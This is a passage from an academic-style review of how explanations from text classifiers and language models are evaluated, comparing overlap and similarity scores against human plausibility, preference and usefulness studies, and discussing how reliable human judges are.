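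The other score averages the drop in the classifier's confidence as a program deletes the top words one after another. If f(x) is the probability of the predicted label and f(x∖1..k) is that probability after deleting the first k words, the score for one text is:

AOPC = (1 / (K + 1)) × Σ [f(x) − f(x∖1..k)], summed from k = 1 to K

Nguyen set K to 10 and averaged the result over all texts. The metric is closely related to comprehensiveness, since both measure how much the model depends on the highlighted words.

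The workers' results correlated moderately with these automatic scores, and other factors also affected their judgements. This matters for the redundancy argument, although it isn't a test of overlap. Forward simulation reflects, at least partly, how much the classifier relies on the words, whereas annotators choose their words without seeing a classifier. Such a study could therefore detect something that overlap would miss. Because the correlation was only moderate, researchers can't treat deletion scores and human guesses as interchangeable.

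Part of the mismatch may come from the automatic scores themselves. On film reviews, the switching point for saliency had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the classifier's confidence in its prediction. When the classifier is more confident, more words have to be removed before its prediction changes, however good the explanation is.

### When judges prefer what annotators taught

Conditions were more favourable to the redundancy argument in a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues. They trained two convolutional neural networks (an older kind of network that detects short patterns of words) on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. Both networks weight every sentence. One learned its weights from the annotated rationales, while the other learned attention weights from the labels alone.

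For each test review, the researchers highlighted the three sentences with the highest weights. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two copies of the review, one highlighted by each network, along with the predicted label. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or said the two were equal. The study included only the 166 reviews (out of 200) that both networks had classified correctly. At least two workers who had passed a test question had to agree on each result.

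| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on annotated rationales vs attention alone | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Attention alone vs random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

For reviews where workers had a preference, they chose the network trained on annotated rationales about twice as often as the attention network. The sentences it selected were often more relevant. For one positive review, its top sentence was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the attention network's top sentence described the restrictions of New York society.

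This indirectly supports the claim that people find rationales more acceptable the closer they are to the annotations. Strout and colleagues could not compute overlap because the 200 test reviews had no annotated rationales. But one network had learned which sentences annotators mark, so its highlights would very probably have scored higher on overlap, and the workers preferred them.

The ties are also informative. The two networks highlighted exactly the same three sentences in only about 1% of reviews, but workers called the highlights equal in 36%. So in at least a third of the reviews, workers saw different evidence and had no preference. (Some of those ties may mean that neither set of sentences was any good.)

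Overlap scores could treat many of these cases as ties too, if the annotations covered enough of the evidence. Annotators marked about eight sentences in each training review. Two networks that each highlighted three of those eight would have the same precision and recall, even if they chose different sentences. If an annotator had marked only three sentences, one network could score 1 and the other 0, even if readers found both equally convincing. Exhaustive annotations therefore make a human preference study less necessary, at least for texts with many separate reasons for the same label.

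### Judging whether an answer is right

People often read an explanation to decide whether to trust an answer. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) studied this in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, using HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions. Each question comes with the opening paragraphs of ten Wikipedia articles, and answering it requires combining information from two of them. Annotators marked the sentences needed to find the answer. A model has to answer the question and highlight its own supporting sentences.

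Schuff and colleagues describe a model that gave a correct answer and highlighted two sentences. One was among the two that annotators marked, and the other was irrelevant. Precision and recall were both 0.5, so F1 was also 0.5. But the marked sentence it missed contained the answer, so the user had no way to check it. If the model had highlighted that sentence instead of the other marked one, F1 would still have been 0.5, but the user could at least have seen where the answer came from.

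They also point out the opposite failure. A model may give a wrong answer and highlight exactly the sentences that led to it. Users could then see the mistake, but F1 would be 0 if those sentences weren't in the annotation.

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that don't need annotations. To compute the fact-removal score (FARM), a program removes up to k of the sentences the model highlighted, starting with the most relevant, and records the share of answers that change (c_rel). It then removes sentences the model considered irrelevant and again records the share of answers that change (c_irr).

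FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

The answer-location score (LocA) depends on whether the answer appears in the highlighted sentences. I is the number of answers inside them, O is the number outside, and A is the total.

LocA = I / (A + O)

They tested a recurrent neural network from 2019 and two changes to it. The "select and forget" version chooses its supporting sentences first, then finds the answer using only those. The other change adds a training penalty for mismatched answers and explanations, including when the model gives the annotated explanation with a wrong answer, the combination that hurt A2R+P. The table also includes joint F1, which combines the answer and explanation scores and determines the official HotpotQA ranking.

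| Model | Explanation F1 | Joint F1 | FARM, k = 4 | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.793 | 0.525 | 0.662 | 0.605 |
| Select and forget | 0.801 | 0.507 | 0.755 | 0.706 |
| Training penalty | 0.756 | 0.497 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Both changes | 0.775 | 0.490 | 0.766 | 0.756 |

The original model is best on joint F1 and worst on the two new scores, FARM and LocA, while the model with both changes is the reverse. In a user study, Schuff and colleagues found that their modified models made people better at judging whether an answer was correct, and that FARM and LocA predicted people's behaviour better than F1 did. A researcher following the official ranking would have kept the original model, which helped users less.

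The new scores have a weakness of their own, because neither penalises long explanations. A model that highlighted every sentence would always include the answer. The training penalty made the model highlight more, which raised recall from 0.85 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.78 to 0.67. This could account for some of its improvement on LocA, but not for the gain from "select and forget", where precision and recall hardly changed. Schuff and colleagues designed both the models and the scores that did well in their study, so an independent replication would make the result more convincing.

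The study doesn't contradict the redundancy argument as it applies to plausibility, because catching a wrong answer is a different task, and the annotators never had a wrong answer to check.

If further studies confirm that LocA or FARM scores correlate with what users can do, researchers can compute those scores for later models instead of running a user study for each one.

### Asking the annotators' question again

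In a 2026 study, Muscato and colleagues gave judges a task much closer to the original annotators'. Five judges of different ages, genders and nationalities assessed 40 HateXplain posts, each shown with a BERT model's predicted label and highlights. Besides faithfulness and ease of understanding, they rated plausibility from 1 to 5. The researchers asked them to consider whether the highlights made sense and whether they would select similar words to justify the label.

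The second half of that question nearly repeats the annotation task, so the five judges mostly add a larger and perhaps more diverse sample of opinions. They could have provided the same opinions by highlighting the words themselves.

The study does add information when the model is wrong, because judges assessed the highlights against the predicted label, while most or all of the original annotators may have justified a different one. Muscato and colleagues drew their posts from four groups, one for each combination of correct or wrong label and correct or wrong rationale. Average ratings for each group would have shown how far judges and annotations diverge, especially where a "correct" rationale accompanied a wrong label. However, they report ratings for only two posts and no correlation between ratings and overlap.

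They chose those two posts to contrast high and low agreement among the judges.

| | High-agreement post | Low-agreement post |
|---|---|---|
| Content | insults moderate Muslims who don't oppose extremists | jokes that girls in the Boy Scouts should bring sandwiches |
| Highlights include | "extremists", "dog", "terrorist", "if", "do", "who" | "joining", "better", "be", "bring", "real", "women" |
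| Plausibility ratings | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The model's highlights for the first post include several function words but leave out "worthless", which is part of the insult. These choices would probably lower an overlap score, since annotators seldom mark words like "if". Four of the five judges still gave the highlights a 4. The openly abusive words seem to have been enough to make the label understandable.

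In the second post, the insult depends on a stereotype about women making sandwiches, and no single word is abusive. The model highlighted "bring" and "real" but not "sandwiches". The judges' ratings ranged from 1 to 4, which Muscato and colleagues attribute to the post's implicit language, which is open to interpretation. If they are right, the new judges mostly reproduced a kind of disagreement that could already have been found in the annotations, since the dataset's annotators often disagreed too.

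The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it has two parts but allows only one rating. A judge who thinks the highlights make sense but would have chosen "sandwiches" could answer yes to the first part and no to the second. Asking only whether the highlighted words justify the label would have avoided this and given the researchers an answer they couldn't get from the annotations.

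## Written rationales scored both ways: similarity to annotations, human preference and usefulness

A machine and an annotator giving the same reason will often highlight the same words, but may use quite different words if they write it out. A single written rationale therefore covers much less of what readers would accept than a single highlighted one does.

In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) give an example from a task about images. If the question is "Is the girl happy?" and the answer is yes, one correct explanation is "Because she has a big smile on her face". "Because her team just scored a goal" may be just as correct, but the two explanations share only the words "because", "her" and "a".

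### What similarity scores count

Researchers usually compare a machine's text with a reference, which here is the annotated rationale, using one of these scores:

- BLEU counts how many of the machine's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It penalises texts that are shorter than the reference.
- ROUGE was designed for the reverse question, how much of the reference reappears in the machine's text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and papers often report it as an F1.
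- BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "film" can match "movie".

With the sentence about the smile as the reference, a hand calculation gives these scores:

| Machine's explanation for "yes" | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Because her team just scored a goal | 0.38 | 0 |
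| Because she has a big frown on her face | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The explanation with the frown supports the opposite answer, but it scores far better than the correct explanation. BERTScore would probably have the same problem, because "smile" and "frown" occur in similar contexts.

Kayser and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings in what they describe as the largest such study at the time. People first answered the question themselves, then said whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, report that BERTScore had the highest correlation with the human ratings of the ten scores in that study, but the correlation was still weak. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration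 for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, used human judges because automatic scores correlate weakly with human ratings, citing Kayser and colleagues and Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021).

Kayser and colleagues also had people rate the annotated explanations in three datasets. Between 9% and 17% of the ratings were "no" or "weak no", so a machine that copied the annotated explanations word for word would still sometimes produce one that people reject.

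### When judges prefer the machine's explanation

Premise 3 of the redundancy argument is that people find a rationale more acceptable the closer it is to the annotation. This can't be true in general if people prefer some machine rationales to the annotations.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They gave it a few worked examples followed by a new question and its correct answer, and it wrote an explanation. Crowd workers then saw GPT-3's explanation next to the dataset's own and chose the better one or called it a tie. Three workers judged each question, with 250 questions per dataset.

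The researchers ran the comparison three times. In the first run, the worked examples contained explanations from the dataset. For the second, the researchers replaced these with explanations they had carefully written themselves. In the third, GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question, and a smaller model trained on workers' judgements picked one. Each cell below gives the share of choices for GPT-3's explanation, then the share for the dataset's. The rest were ties.

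| Dataset | Examples from the dataset | Examples by the researchers | Researchers' examples plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% / 20.3% | 78.9% / 7.2% | 93.5% / 2.9% |
| ECQA | 34.4% / 52.7% | 45.7% / 44.5% | 70.1% / 19.9% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% / 63.6% | 40.7% / 49.6% | 43.2% / 49.9% |

The CoS-E result is unsurprising because few of its rationales explain anything. ECQA is a much better dataset, but workers liked GPT-3's explanations about as much as ECQA's once GPT-3 had better examples, and clearly preferred them with the filter. On e-SNLI, workers never preferred GPT-3 overall, though they chose its explanation in about two-fifths of cases.

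The filtered ECQA result needs care because agreement among the workers was close to chance (an alpha of 0.05). But random choices would have split about evenly between the two sides, so the low alpha more likely means that workers generally preferred GPT-3 but disagreed about which questions were the exceptions.

A similarity score penalises machine text for differing from the reference, even when the machine text is better. One CoS-E question asks for the result of applying for a job. The annotated rationale is "being employed applying for job", and GPT-3 wrote "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." All three workers preferred GPT-3's version, but its ROUGE-1 F1 against the annotation is 0.53, while a copy of the annotation would score 1.

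This could also mislead a researcher who is choosing between two versions of a system. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked workers to compare the explanations GPT-3 wrote from each set of worked examples. Workers preferred the ones based on the researchers' examples by 79.6% to 6.9% on CoS-E and by 74.7% to 15.9% on ECQA. GPT-3 tends to imitate its examples, so the less popular explanations were probably closer to the references. With examples from CoS-E, it reproduced the stray sentence about rivers. The study didn't measure similarity, but a researcher relying on a similarity score would probably have chosen the wrong examples.

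### What the preference means

Judges can prefer an explanation without learning more from it. In separate ratings, workers said that GPT-3's explanations added much less new information than ECQA's (a mean of 0.1 against 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1) and supported the answer less well, but they judged them acceptable more often. Across all the explanations, acceptability correlated at 0.31 with grammar but only 0.05 with new information.

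ECQA may also have been at a disadvantage because its rationales discuss the wrong options too. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that they didn't ask workers to assess that discussion, which may be why workers often said ECQA's explanations contained too much information. Someone who wanted to know why the other options were wrong might have preferred ECQA.

Annotations did much better in Marasović and colleagues' study. Judges chose from the same four answers that Kayser and colleagues used, and gave annotated explanations an average plausibility of 76.3 out of 100 across four datasets, compared with 50.6 for GPT-3's.

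The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Marasović and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with worked examples from the datasets, and when Wiegreffe and colleagues did the same, workers also preferred the annotations in ECQA and e-SNLI. Marasović and colleagues also showed judges the annotated explanation alongside the machine's to give them a point of reference. This could have led judges to mark down good explanations that differed from the annotated one.

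*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller comparison on 100 rationales for CommonsenseQA, whose questions both CoS-E and ECQA use. A 20-billion-parameter model wrote the machine rationales.

| | Human rationales | Machine rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Grammatical | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gives new information | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Supports the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 |
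| Complete | 0.82 | 0.65 |

With 100 items, only the gap in completeness is large enough to take seriously. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the instructions, which encouraged annotators to be comprehensive.

Whether annotated rationales are a good enough target depends on the dataset and the model. CoS-E's rationales were already worse than GPT-3's, while e-SNLI's were still slightly better. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, so the rationales in more datasets are probably now worse than what models write.

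### The case for similarity scores

A score that is unreliable for single explanations can still rank models correctly, because errors partly cancel out when scores are averaged. Results from Marasović and colleagues give some support for this. They trained three sizes of a question-answering model on 48 examples per task (for e-SNLI, T5, a closely related model) and compared them with GPT-3. Both BERTScore and plausibility rose with each increase in size from the smallest model to the 3-billion-parameter model.

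The 3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on BERTScore in three of the four datasets, although judges found GPT-3's explanations more plausible in all four. This disagreement mostly reflects how the researchers used BERTScore, rather than a failure of the metric itself. They gave an explanation a score of zero whenever the model's answer was wrong, and GPT-3 was less accurate in those three datasets. The judges saw only explanations for correct answers.

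Dividing each model's BERTScore by its accuracy gives the average for correct answers, without the zeros for wrong ones. Each cell below gives that average, then the plausibility, both out of 100. The task in SBIC, the only new dataset here, is to decide whether a social media post is offensive.

| Model | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.0 / 16.7 | 88.6 / 25.5 | 90.6 / 13.8 | 96.7 / 58.0 |
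| Large | 90.3 / 32.7 | 89.2 / 30.3 | 90.9 / 25.6 | 96.3 / 61.8 |
| 3 billion parameters | 90.5 / 41.6 | 89.5 / 34.2 | 91.0 / 33.4 | 96.1 / 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 91.4 / 42.4 | 89.8 / 45.1 | 91.4 / 42.2 | 96.4 / 72.7 |

On e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, the corrected BERTScore ranks all four models in the same order as the judges did. This is the best evidence here for the redundancy argument for written rationales. But the scores differ little between models. On ComVE, plausibility triples from the smallest model to GPT-3 while BERTScore rises by less than one point, and some of the differences between neighbouring models are small enough to be rounding error. A researcher could reasonably use such a score to discard a bad model, but not to choose between two good ones.

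SBIC is the exception, probably because every inoffensive post has the same reference explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive." Models learn to produce that sentence for posts they identify as inoffensive, so they match the reference exactly when they are right. The average BERTScore therefore depends heavily on which posts the model gets right. On the offensive posts alone, plausibility rose from 21.4 for the smallest model to 52.6 for GPT-3.

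Comparison with the reference works well for the inoffensive posts, because there is only one thing to say and judges rated it about 95 out of 100. Similarity scores should also do better where a good explanation has to include particular facts. For example, an explanation that Iggy Pop was named after his father has to include both men's names. Even then, a score that weights every word equally would be a poor check on the facts, because one wrong name or date hardly changes it.

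Cost is the other argument for similarity scores. Marasović and colleagues tested each prompt on 60 sets of 350 examples, or 21,000 explanations. They paid each judge $1 per ten examples and had three judges rate each example, so human ratings of all 21,000 would have cost $6,300 per prompt. But their human study used only 360 examples for each model and dataset, which comes to $108 before platform fees. Similarity scores are worth having for a search over many prompts, but the saving is a weak reason to skip human judges for the final comparison.

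### Whether a rationale helps someone answer

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested usefulness by having people answer each question before and after reading a machine's rationale. They used StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and OBQA, which has multiple-choice science questions. They avoided commonsense questions and sentence pairs because people already do better than models on those and have little to learn from the rationale.

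Three models wrote the rationales: GPT-3, T5-3B and the smaller T5-Large. Five people answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer before and after. They then put each rationale in one of three categories:

| Category | Majority answer | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | wrong before, right after | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | wrong after | 35.0% | 54.9% |
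| Unsure | right before and after | 47.2% | 29.9% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of these rationales is far from satisfactory. GPT-3 did best on StrategyQA, where 20.3% of its rationales were useful. T5-Large answered the most StrategyQA questions correctly, but it also had the most "not useful" rationales (44.1%), so a model's accuracy was a poor indicator of whether its rationales would help other people.

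The share of useful rationales is low partly because of how usefulness is defined. A rationale can only be useful if the person was wrong at first, and people were right at first in at least 47% of the StrategyQA cases. At most 53% were wrong, so the rationales corrected at least a third of the wrong answers on StrategyQA, and at least 22% on OBQA.

The categories also don't show whether the rationales helped overall. "Not useful" combines people who were wrong both times with people who were right until the rationale misled them. The rationales could have raised accuracy on StrategyQA by as much as 18 percentage points if they misled nobody, or lowered it by 17 if everyone in the "not useful" category had started with the right answer.

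A rationale can also be useful despite a factual error. One question asks whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. In the machine's rationale, the movement begins in the late 1600s and Capone is born in 1888. The rationale counts as useful because it led people to the right answer, "yes", even though its date for the movement is wrong by more than two centuries. People judging plausibility might have rejected it if they knew the correct date.

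### Why similarity didn't predict usefulness

Joshi and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how similar each machine rationale was to the annotated one, then tested whether similarity differed across the three categories. They used the correlation ratio, which is 0 if the average BERTScore is the same in every category and 1 if the categories account for all the variation in it. The ratio was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OBQA. Squared, these figures show that the categories account for at most 0.3% of the variation. Useful and useless rationales were, on average, about equally similar to the annotations.

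The annotations themselves were useful. In a further experiment on StrategyQA, people answered a new question related to the original, again before and after reading the rationale for the original question. Annotated rationales improved their answers more than any model's rationales did. So bad annotations don't explain why resembling them failed to make a model's rationale useful.

One likely reason is that usefulness depends on what the reader already knows. The same rationale would count as "unsure" for people who already had the answer and "useful" for people who didn't, and comparing two texts doesn't account for this difference. BERTScore also varies little, as in the results from Marasović and colleagues, and it barely changes when a rationale contains a single wrong fact that can mislead a reader.

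BERTScore predicts little on StrategyQA, even though the dataset should suit similarity scores. Joshi and colleagues chose tasks where the reasoning leaves limited room for subjectivity, and the annotated rationales list the facts needed for the answer. BERTScore therefore seems unlikely to do better on questions with many good explanations.

People also rated eight properties of each rationale, including grammar, factual accuracy, conciseness and whether it leaked the answer. No single property was enough to predict usefulness. The most predictive pair was good grammar and a leaked answer, which isn't surprising, since a reader who is told the answer can repeat it. Studies of usefulness can therefore score empty rationales too highly, as the tests with models in an earlier section did.

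### GEN-U, a score without a reference

The further experiment on StrategyQA gave Joshi and colleagues the idea for an automatic score. They used three kinds of related question:

- a rephrased question, such as whether Iggy Pop's name was "derived from" his father, instead of whether he was named after him
- a counterfactual question, which needs the same facts but has the opposite answer, such as whether the Moscow Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland, instead of whether it could fit inside
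- a question with similar reasoning, such as whether oranges can be bad for health, instead of whether fruits rich in vitamin C can be

Rationales that had helped people with the original question also helped them with the new ones. Rationales from the "not useful" category often made people's answers worse.

GEN-U replaces the people in this experiment with two small language models. One answers the related questions without the rationale, and the other answers them with it. Each related question gets a value:

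- 1 if the answer was wrong without the rationale and right with it
- 0 if it was right both times
- −1 if it was wrong with the rationale

The rationale's GEN-U score is the most common value among its related questions. For example, if five questions get 1, 1, 0, 1 and −1, the score is 1.

Counterfactual questions make it harder for a rationale to score well by leaking the answer. A rationale that says little more than "yes" would push the model towards "yes" on a question whose answer is now "no". This only partly solves the problem, because a leaked answer still helps with the rephrased questions.

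Joshi and colleagues report an association of 0.227 between GEN-U and the human categories, compared with 0.035 for whether the model's own answer was right. Both figures are Theil's U, which measures how much of the uncertainty about the category disappears once the score is known. They also list 0.041 for BERTScore, but that is a correlation ratio, so it isn't on the same scale. GEN-U is probably better than BERTScore here, but these figures aren't enough to tell by how much. Joshi and colleagues describe GEN-U's correlation with usefulness as low.

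They then trained T5-Large to write rationales with higher GEN-U scores and repeated the human study.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| Not useful | 44.1% | 40.2% |
| Correct answers by the model | 67.0% | 65.1% |

With 458 test questions, the gain in useful rationales comes to about nine questions, which could easily be chance.

GEN-U requires no annotated rationales, but it does require related questions with known answers. GPT-3 wrote these questions and crowd workers had to check them, so people check questions instead of writing rationales. Researchers could reuse the questions for any number of models, as they could with annotations.

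### Comparing meaning instead of words

Researchers can also keep the reference but compare what the texts mean. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls ROUGE and BERTScore unsuitable when more than one rationale is valid. The paper doesn't test this claim, but the claim fits the evidence from the earlier studies. The paper's tasks are detecting sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language, where people often disagree about the label itself.

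Lu and colleagues didn't give up references altogether. Their datasets had no human rationales, so GPT-4o wrote some, and the researchers checked a sample of 500. Each reference has one part that justifies the majority label and another that says why people might disagree. During training, a second language model scored how well each part of a new rationale matched the reference in content, on a scale from 1 to 3. (Whether language models can replace human judges is a separate question.)

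For the final evaluation, Lu and colleagues had two people rate 300 rationales from 1 to 5 on criteria that didn't involve comparison with a reference rationale. Soundness rose from 2.78 for the original model to 3.73 for the fully trained one, acknowledgment of uncertainty rose from 2.85 to 3.99, and readability stayed at 4.82. The fully trained model had learned from reference rationales and been rewarded for matching their content, so these ratings suggest that the redundancy argument is stronger when the comparison is about content. It isn't a clean test, because they also rewarded the model for matching its confidence to the level of disagreement among annotators. Most of the gain in soundness came before the reward stage, when the model was learning to imitate the references.

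### Storing judgements instead of references

Wiegreffe and colleagues made human judgements reusable in another way. For each task, they collected about 19,000 judgements of whether a GPT-3 explanation was acceptable, then trained a model to predict them and used it as a filter. The table shows how often each method of choosing among GPT-3's five explanations picked one that all three workers accepted.

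| How the explanation was chosen | CommonsenseQA | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3's most probable explanation | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that saw only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Filter that also saw the question and answer | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

When workers who had taken no part in the earlier tasks assessed the sentence pairs, the full filter still found an acceptable explanation more often than choosing GPT-3's most probable one did (35.0% of the time, compared with 31.6%).

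This weakens the objection that researchers pay for human ratings they can use only once. A filter can learn to accept explanations that no annotator wrote, whereas a similarity score is high only for explanations that resemble the reference. But the filter given only the explanation did much better than chance, so it must have learned partly from style. All of its training examples came from GPT-3, so anyone using it to score a different model would first have to check it against new human judgements.

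## How reliable the human studies are

The last two sections treated people's judgements as the standard that overlap and similarity scores should match. Judges also make errors, so a new study is worth running only if those errors are small or mostly cancel out.

### Agreement among judges

When people judge rationales, they often agree only slightly more than they would by chance. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate written explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers accepted only workers in the United States with at least 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. Even so, agreement was so low that they replaced the workers with graduate students, whom they trained and tested first.

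| Study | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, highlights in film reviews | guess the model's prediction | kappa 0.25 |
| | rate own confidence, 1–4 | kappa 0.13 |
| | rate how well the highlights fit, 1–5 | kappa 0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues, written rationales for commonsense questions | score five qualities on three-point scales | kappa 0.34 |
| Huang and colleagues, crowd workers | rate informativeness and clarity, 1–7 | alpha 0.14 |
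| Huang and colleagues, trained students | the same | alpha 0.72 |

Most of these figures are lower than the alpha of 0.49 among the people who highlighted words in HateXplain. This doesn't show that annotators are more reliable than judges, because an annotator decides whether to mark each word, while a judge gives one score to a whole rationale. Fleiss' kappa, which Chan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used, also ignores the order of a scale, so it treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement.

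Kappa also depends on how many of the rationales are good. Suppose two judges agree on 86 of 100 rationales. If each judge accepts 50, kappa is 0.72. If most of the rationales are good and each judge accepts 90, kappa is only 0.22, because the judges would agree on 82 by chance.

In forward simulation, judges can be mostly right and still have a low kappa. Suppose the model predicts "positive" and "negative" equally often, and two judges each guess its prediction correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of the texts, which gives a kappa of 0.36. A kappa of 0.25 is therefore weaker evidence against a simulation study than it seems.

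### What averaging can rescue

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Averaging over many texts similarly reduces the effect of individual errors when researchers compare methods.

In the simulation by Chan and colleagues, five judges guessed the prediction for 50 sentences, which gives 250 judgements for each method. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ would be

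SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/250 + p₂(1 − p₂)/250 )

A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. The table shows four comparisons. Its last column assumes the worst case, in which all five judges of a sentence are right or wrong together. The study would then have only 50 independent results for each method, and the standard errors would be √5 times larger.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Gap in standard errors, worst case |
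|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLM-FP (83.6%) and annotated rationales (81.2%) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| DLM-FP (83.6%) and AA-FP (72.0%) | 11.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| No highlights (92.0%) and annotated rationales (81.2%) | 10.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Annotated rationales (81.2%) and A2R+P (41.2%) | 40.0 | 4.0 | 10 | 4.5 |

Chan and colleagues say that DLM-FP slightly beats the annotated rationales and count this as support for their method. But the gap is smaller than one standard error even on the most generous assumption. The two figures also measure different things, because judges guessed the model's prediction in one case and the target label in the other. The poor result for A2R+P can't be chance even in the worst case, so that finding is clear even though the judges agreed little with each other.

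The true errors probably lie between the two extremes. Some sentences are harder than others, so the judgements of one sentence tend to be right or wrong together. Some judges are also better than others. Chan and colleagues print "± 9.73" beside the accuracy for SGT+P. If that is the standard deviation among the five judges, it is well above the 5.6 points that chance alone would produce with 50 sentences each. But every method used the same 50 sentences, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out when two methods are compared.

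For the same money, it is better to add sentences than to add judges per sentence. If judgements of the same sentence have a correlation of 0.25, then 250 judgements spread over 50 sentences, five on each, are worth about 125 independent ones. One judgement on each of 250 sentences would be worth 250. Some sentences still need several judges so that agreement can be measured. Small gaps would still be hard to detect, because a gap of 2.4 points would equal two standard errors only with about 2,000 sentences, and the SST test set has 1,821.

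Averaging does less for single rationales. A standard estimate of the reliability of an average over k judges, the Spearman–Brown formula, is

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of one judge. With the kappa of 0.16 as a rough value for ρ, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.49. It would take about 21 judges to reach 0.8. A study like this can therefore rank methods that are far apart, but it can't say much about which individual rationales are good.

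### Rationales that sway their judges

Averaging across judges removes only the errors that differ between them. If a rationale misleads all of them in the same direction, a larger panel makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how far machine-written arguments change people's views of everyday questions. They took 50 questions about social situations and 50 about general common sense, each with the right answer and one wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer.

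People then rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both, making 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from their earlier study of the same questions, in which people saw no arguments. The first row of the table is calculated from the changes they report.

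| Average rating by people | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | General, right answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered those answers' ratings by more than a point. The shift in the distribution of ratings was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons with the earlier study. The exception was arguments for answers to social questions (p = 0.069).

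Oddly, people rated right answers lower when shown arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may take a defence of an obvious answer as a sign that it is less certain than they thought. The difference could also arise because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier round of data collection.

Comparing arguments for an answer with arguments against it avoids this problem because both sets of ratings come from the new study. The two sets differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points in all four columns, so whether an argument was for or against the answer clearly affected its rating.

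The arguments also made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Without arguments, right answers scored 1.76 points higher than wrong ones on social questions and 1.94 higher on general ones. With a supporting argument for each answer, the gaps fell to 1.03 and 1.05. Showing both arguments didn't restore the gaps, because it brought the wrong answers close to their original ratings but left the right answers about 0.7 points too low.

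These effects may be larger than a typical rationale would produce, because Palta and colleagues chose GPT-4o for writing the most convincing arguments of four models in a pilot study. Participants rated the answers, not the arguments. A judge who finds a wrong answer more believable will probably also think better of the rationale for it, but the experiment didn't test this. We can also learn little from the results about highlights, which can't add an argument to the text.

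If a study is meant to measure plausibility, a judge who is convinced by a rationale and rates it highly has rated it correctly. It would be an error to then treat that rating as evidence that the rationale is sound or that the model's answer is right.

Annotators who wrote their reasons before seeing any machine output have the advantage of not being influenced by it. They were still under some influence, because they usually saw the dataset's label and had to justify it. The advantage may not extend to newer datasets. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that crowd workers use ChatGPT to write text annotations, and that the people paying them can hardly tell.

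A study can recover part of this advantage by asking judges for their own answer before showing them the rationale, as Kayser and colleagues did. Asking for their reasons too would protect the judges further, but they would then be writing new annotations.

### Training and testing the judges

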